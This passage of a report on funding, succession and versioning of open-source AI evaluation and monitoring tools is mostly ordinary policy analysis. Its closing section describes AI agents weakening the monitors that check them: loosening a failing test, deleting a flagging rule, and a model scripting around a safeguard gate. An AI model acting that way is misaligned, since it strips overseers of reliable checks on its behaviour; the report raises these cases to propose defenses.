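Buyers can also share the checking. The European Commission's standard lets financial firms rely on certifications and independent audit reports, and organise pooled audits with other customers of the same supplier. If ten customers accepted one $35,000 annual assessment and split the bill equally, each would pay $3,500 a year. However, any mistake in the assessment could affect all ten. A security certificate also might not reveal that only one person can release a new version, so each buyer should still ask the supplier about this.

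Standard wording would save money too. A six-person company can build one nightly export for all its customers, but it can't afford a lawyer to negotiate ten different exit clauses. Article 25(4) of the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could include a common export format and notice period.

A buyer that wants continuity can pay for the yearly exit test, the backup and the supplier's time. Paying a year's fee in advance can also help a young company plan, but the buyer may lose that money if the company closes. Quarterly payments would reduce the possible loss and still give the supplier some security.

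The objection applies much more to expensive certificates and open-ended liability than to the continuity terms in the insurer's contract. A supplier can answer the quarterly questions in an hour, generate most of its dependency list automatically and build the export once. The buyer loses little by rejecting a supplier that won't say how many people can repair its monitor. If the supplier says only one person can, the buyer can still hire it for work that could safely stop for a month.

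## Paying for maintenance and arranging succession

Contract terms don't protect the users of a free tool, because nobody has promised them anything. Someone has to pay the maintainers or do the work for them, and the maintainers have to make sure others can take over when they leave.

### Why a popular tool can go unfunded

Suppose 200 companies use a free evaluation suite that costs $300,000 a year to maintain, and each would lose $10,000 a year if the maintenance stopped. Together they would lose $2 million, far more than the maintenance costs, but no company will spend $300,000 to avoid losing $10,000. They could cover the cost by paying $1,500 each, but each company would save money by letting the other 199 pay. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) describes this free-rider problem across open-source software. A very large user may maintain a tool alone, as Anthropic did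 with Petri, but then it controls a test that others rely on.

Funding for maintenance often arrives only after a disaster. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed web traffic worldwide. Technology companies then paid into a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative to maintain the library. The blogger sarahbmyers, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, calls such schemes a stopgap, because the money came in moments of crisis and was never enough for code that complex. An evaluation suite that slowly goes stale may never cause a crisis that anyone notices, so it may not attract even this kind of funding.

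Academic careers make the maintenance problem worse. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers have the technical skill to run their own measurement tools, but that their field undervalues infrastructure work. Researchers can publish a paper about a new test, but usually not about repairing someone else's old one.

Project grants suit maintenance poorly because they normally pay for results the applicant can describe in advance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, is paying €464,160 for nine packages of work on the FreeBSD operating system between October 2026 and January 2027 (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). Inspect's maintainers could hardly list their repairs in advance, because they don't know which AI company will change its interface next.

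Some grants do cover upkeep. The Sovereign Tech Agency's €377,300 contract for the programming language Scala includes maintenance of its core libraries (Jovanovic, 2026, *The Sovereign Tech Fund invests in Scala*). But the contract lasts two years, and the libraries will need repairs after that. Funders can also have budget problems. In 2025, the agency warned applicants in *Applications Open* that decisions might take several months longer because the German parliament hadn't approved a budget.

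### What the main funders pay for

The Sovereign Tech Fund, the Sovereign Tech Agency's main programme, offers contracts that start at €50,000 and usually last between six months and two years. By January 2026 it had invested about €34 million in 95 projects, an average of about €358,000 each. The agency is now piloting a European version with EU money. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asked developers which projects the agency should consider.

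Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, according to its *Reports*. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. AWS, one of its funders, says those grants have paid for full-time security engineers, among other things. Paying a salary suits maintenance better than funding a list of planned tasks because the engineer can deal with whatever breaks.

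That month, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). The money is for open-source security in general, so a library of AI tests would have to compete for it with web servers and operating systems.

GitHub pays maintainers to attend a three-week security programme, and its *Securing the supply chain at scale* describes the first 71 projects to take part. The programme can teach maintainers to protect release credentials, but it doesn't pay for future repairs.

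Philanthropic money for AI evaluation comes in smaller amounts. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists three evaluation grants worth $763,000 in total. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office wanted these tests before its enforcement powers began in August. The remaining $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that presents results in a common format. About 92% of the money paid for new tests with a deadline, and Founders Pledge doesn't describe any funding to maintain them afterwards.

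| Source of money | Amount | Main limit for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund | About €34 million, October 2022 to January 2026 | Each contract covers agreed work and then ends |
| Alpha-Omega | Over $20 million, February 2022 to March 2026 | Pays for security, not for accurate test scores |
| AI developers and cloud companies | $12.5 million, March 2026 | Covers all open-source software; the donors can stop |
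| Founders Pledge, evaluation grants | $763,000, first half of 2026 | Mostly pays for new tests |

Money for maintenance doesn't necessarily go where it would help most. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) gave 718,750 Python packages a maintenance score from 0 to 10. They then multiplied the possible improvement in each score by the number of packages that would benefit, counting the package itself and all that depend on it, directly or indirectly. For example, raising a package's score from 4 to 10 counts as 6,000 points if 1,000 packages would benefit.

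730 packages, or 0.1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the possible improvement. The packages covered by each of three existing funding schemes accounted for only 23% to 28%. About 43% of the 730 had a single maintainer, though this count assumes that every project under a personal account has only one maintainer. Only a third linked to a donation page, but 97% gave contact details, so a funder could write to nearly all of them.

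This method would overlook many oversight tools. People run an evaluation suite directly, and few other packages depend on it, so Inspect Evals would score low even though two governments use it. A funder of oversight tools should instead ask which decisions depend on a tool's results.

### Whether payment improves maintenance

Domenech Burin's study comes closest to measuring the effect of funding. Domenech Burin, who works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, compared 12 repositories from four projects that the agency funded early on (PyPI, RubyGems, curl and the programming language Fortran) with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar numbers of users and dependents. A statistical model used the unfunded repositories' records and each funded repository's earlier history to estimate how active the funded repository would have been without the money.

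The table shows the estimated changes. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if funding made no difference.

| Activity per quarter | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed code changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Accepted code changes | +176% | 0.04 |
| New problem reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed reports and requests | +127% | 0.16 |
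| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The increase in commits is unsurprising, since the agency had paid for changes to the code. The result for contributors matters more for a project's survival. Funding seems to have bought more work from existing contributors, which doesn't make a project less dependent on them. But the estimates are very uncertain because they cover only 12 funded repositories, and the agency has separate programmes that pay individual maintainers.

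A better comparison would use projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford. Domenech Burin couldn't do this because those projects hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data.

Small donations appear to do less. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) studied 8,028 maintainers who had signed up to receive money through GitHub Sponsors, which lets people donate to developers. It found that only 14.1% had ever received any, and that sponsorship raised their activity slightly and briefly. The scheme had grown to 49,148 eligible users by March 2026, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026), but that figure includes people who have signed up without receiving anything.

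There is some evidence that funded projects are more secure. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) examined the most downloaded Python and npm packages and found that those with certain kinds of funding tended to follow better security practices. The relationship was moderate, and the data came from a single point in time, so the explanation may be that well-run projects find it easier to raise money.

Tidelift, which sells open source maintenance, surveyed 400 maintainers and found that paid ones were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. The gap is much smaller for some practices. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 76% of paid maintainers used two-factor authentication, compared with 68% of unpaid ones, a relative difference of only 12%.

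These studies give moderate evidence that funding increases the work done on a project while the money lasts, but none measures whether funded projects survive longer. A funder could check whether the benefit persists by counting how many people can publish a release, once before a grant and again three years after it ends.

Until someone does that, users of a shared tool would probably do best to pay several people's salaries for several years. With its bridge grant, Inspect Evals had about £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year at that rate. If ten organisations each paid £36,000 a year, losing one would cut the budget by a tenth.

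### Preparing a handover

Suppose two engineers maintain a free monitor that 40 companies use, and one of the engineers plans to leave in June. They should publicly name a successor in January so that person has time to learn the code. By April, the successor should be publishing releases while the departing engineer watches and answers questions.

At least two people also need access to everything required for a release: the code repository, the registry account, the signing keys, the web address and the cloud account. After the attacks on xz Utils and LiteLLM, it would be sensible to require a second person to approve each release using a physical device.

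Adding a second owner to a registry account takes a minute, but recovering an abandoned one can take much longer. Under PyPI's rules, a package generally counts as abandoned only if its owner can't be reached and has published nothing for a year. Until someone gains control of the name, everyone who installs the package by name keeps getting the old version.

A host foundation can hold a project's name, accounts and money so that they don't leave with a maintainer, but it won't necessarily provide engineers. Ingress NGINX belonged to Kubernetes, which a large foundation supports, and the project still closed because too few people worked on it.

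If nobody will take over, the last maintainer should publish an end-of-life notice that gives the date when fixes will stop, lists alternatives and explains how users can check whether they are affected. The npm study found that users remove abandoned packages sooner when there is a notice.

Users of an open-source tool can also fork it, but they then have to persuade others to switch to the renamed version. Forking works best when several companies already employ people who know the code. In March 2024, the company behind the Redis database restricted the software's licence. Within about two weeks, engineers from AWS, Google and other companies had started a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation. Forty small users of a monitor might instead produce several incomplete forks, so they should agree on one and share its costs.

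### Dynabench's move to MLCommons

Dynabench is an example from AI testing of a project that moved to a host organisation. Facebook, now Meta, launched it in 2020 as a website where people try to write questions that a current AI model gets wrong. Other people check the answers, and the confirmed failures become material for harder tests. These tests become outdated more slowly than a fixed list of questions, but they require a working website, running models and a steady supply of volunteers.

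In 2022, Dynabench moved to MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computers run AI. MLCommons already managed benchmarks shared by competing companies, so it had experience agreeing on rules and publishing results. In 2023, researchers used Dynabench for new projects, including Adversarial Nibbler, in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures.

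In a move like this, the new host needs the code, the web address, the user accounts, the collected questions and the right to use them, and it has to pay for the computers that run the models. The new projects are good evidence that the platform still worked after it left Meta, but weaker evidence that the original tests did. A company that relied on one of those tests would have needed to ask MLCommons who was maintaining it.

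The move also made Dynabench somewhat more independent, because Meta no longer controlled it alone. However, Facebook had helped found MLCommons in 2020, and other AI developers and chip makers are also members. As with Meridian Labs, the host's independence depends partly on who funds it.

### Keeping scores comparable

A new maintainer will eventually change how a test works, and users need to know when old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives each test in its Language Model Evaluation Harness a version number, which maintainers are supposed to raise when a change could affect scores. The harness, a free program that runs many tests in a consistent way, prints that number beside each result.

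Small differences in code can greatly change a model's test score. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the harness's version at the time. The implementations worded the questions and determined the model's chosen answer differently. Without a record of the code, someone could have mistaken that gap for a difference between two models.

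Version numbers help only if the maintainer notices that a change matters. They don't show when a hosted judge model has changed or someone has used different settings. Founders Pledge notes that the same model can get different scores on the same test because people don't record the testing conditions. EvalEval's common format is meant to solve this problem, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted it.

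At a handover, the old and new maintainers should score the same saved answers with both versions of the test and publish both results. If ten models all score about three points lower with the new version, users can adjust for the difference, but if the models' order changes, the old ranking was less reliable than it looked.

### Whether AI agents can keep orphaned tools alive

AI agents have made some maintenance much cheaper. They can trace an error to a changed library, write a fix and run the tests, often without help. The repair of Inspect's connection to Claude in October 2026 suited an agent because the cause was narrow and a test could show whether the fix worked. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes maintainers using its AI assistant Copilot to sort vulnerability reports, review code and fix flaws. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest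 in reporting successes.

A simple tool can also be quick to replace. If the maker of the insurer's log converter disappeared, an agent could probably write a new converter in a day. The insurer could then run last year's logs through both converters and compare the results. A replacement monitor is harder to check, because often nobody knows what the correct answer was.

Writing code is also only part of a maintainer's job. Arcadia estimated that Inspect Evals needed at least 68 hours of engineers' work to meet most of its response targets. If writing fixes took 40% of that time and agents cut that portion by nine-tenths, the team would still need about 44 hours, mostly to review changes, answer users and decide what the tests should measure.

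AI also creates extra work. The Linux Foundation says maintainers face "an unprecedented influx of security findings", many of them from automated systems. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a small project receives 40 reports a month and each takes half an hour to assess. If 5% are genuine, about the highest share curl's maintainer saw in late 2025, the project's maintainer would spend 20 hours a month finding two real flaws. An AI agent could sort the reports first, but someone would still have to check whether it was dismissing real ones.

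A person also has to be accountable for each change. If a monitor fails a test, an agent can clear the error by repairing the monitor or by loosening the test, and a reviewer has to know which is right. When a bad payment gets through, the insurer's regulator will want to know who approved the change and won't accept that an agent did.

The most serious difficulty arises when a model maintains the tool that checks it. A developer's coding agent that tidies up its own monitor may delete a rule that flags its usual behavior because it judges that behavior harmless, even if it has no intention to deceive. An Anthropic model similarly treated a safeguard as an obstacle when it wrote a script to work around a gate's outages.

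The developer can reduce this risk by having another company's model review the changes and a person approve them. It should also keep a set of transcripts containing known bad behaviour, stored where the agent can't read or edit them. If a monitor normally flags 190 out of 200 transcripts and flags only 170 after an update, something has clearly gone wrong. But if only two of the 200 involve a particular kind of sabotage, missing both would barely change the total. The developer therefore needs enough examples of each kind of bad behaviour, and a separate score for each kind.

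Cheap repairs could also split a shared tool into many private ones. If an evaluation suite lost its maintainers and 40 companies had AI agents repair their own copies, every copy might work but give a different score for the same model. The companies would save on programming, but they would still need to pay someone to maintain a common version to compare results.
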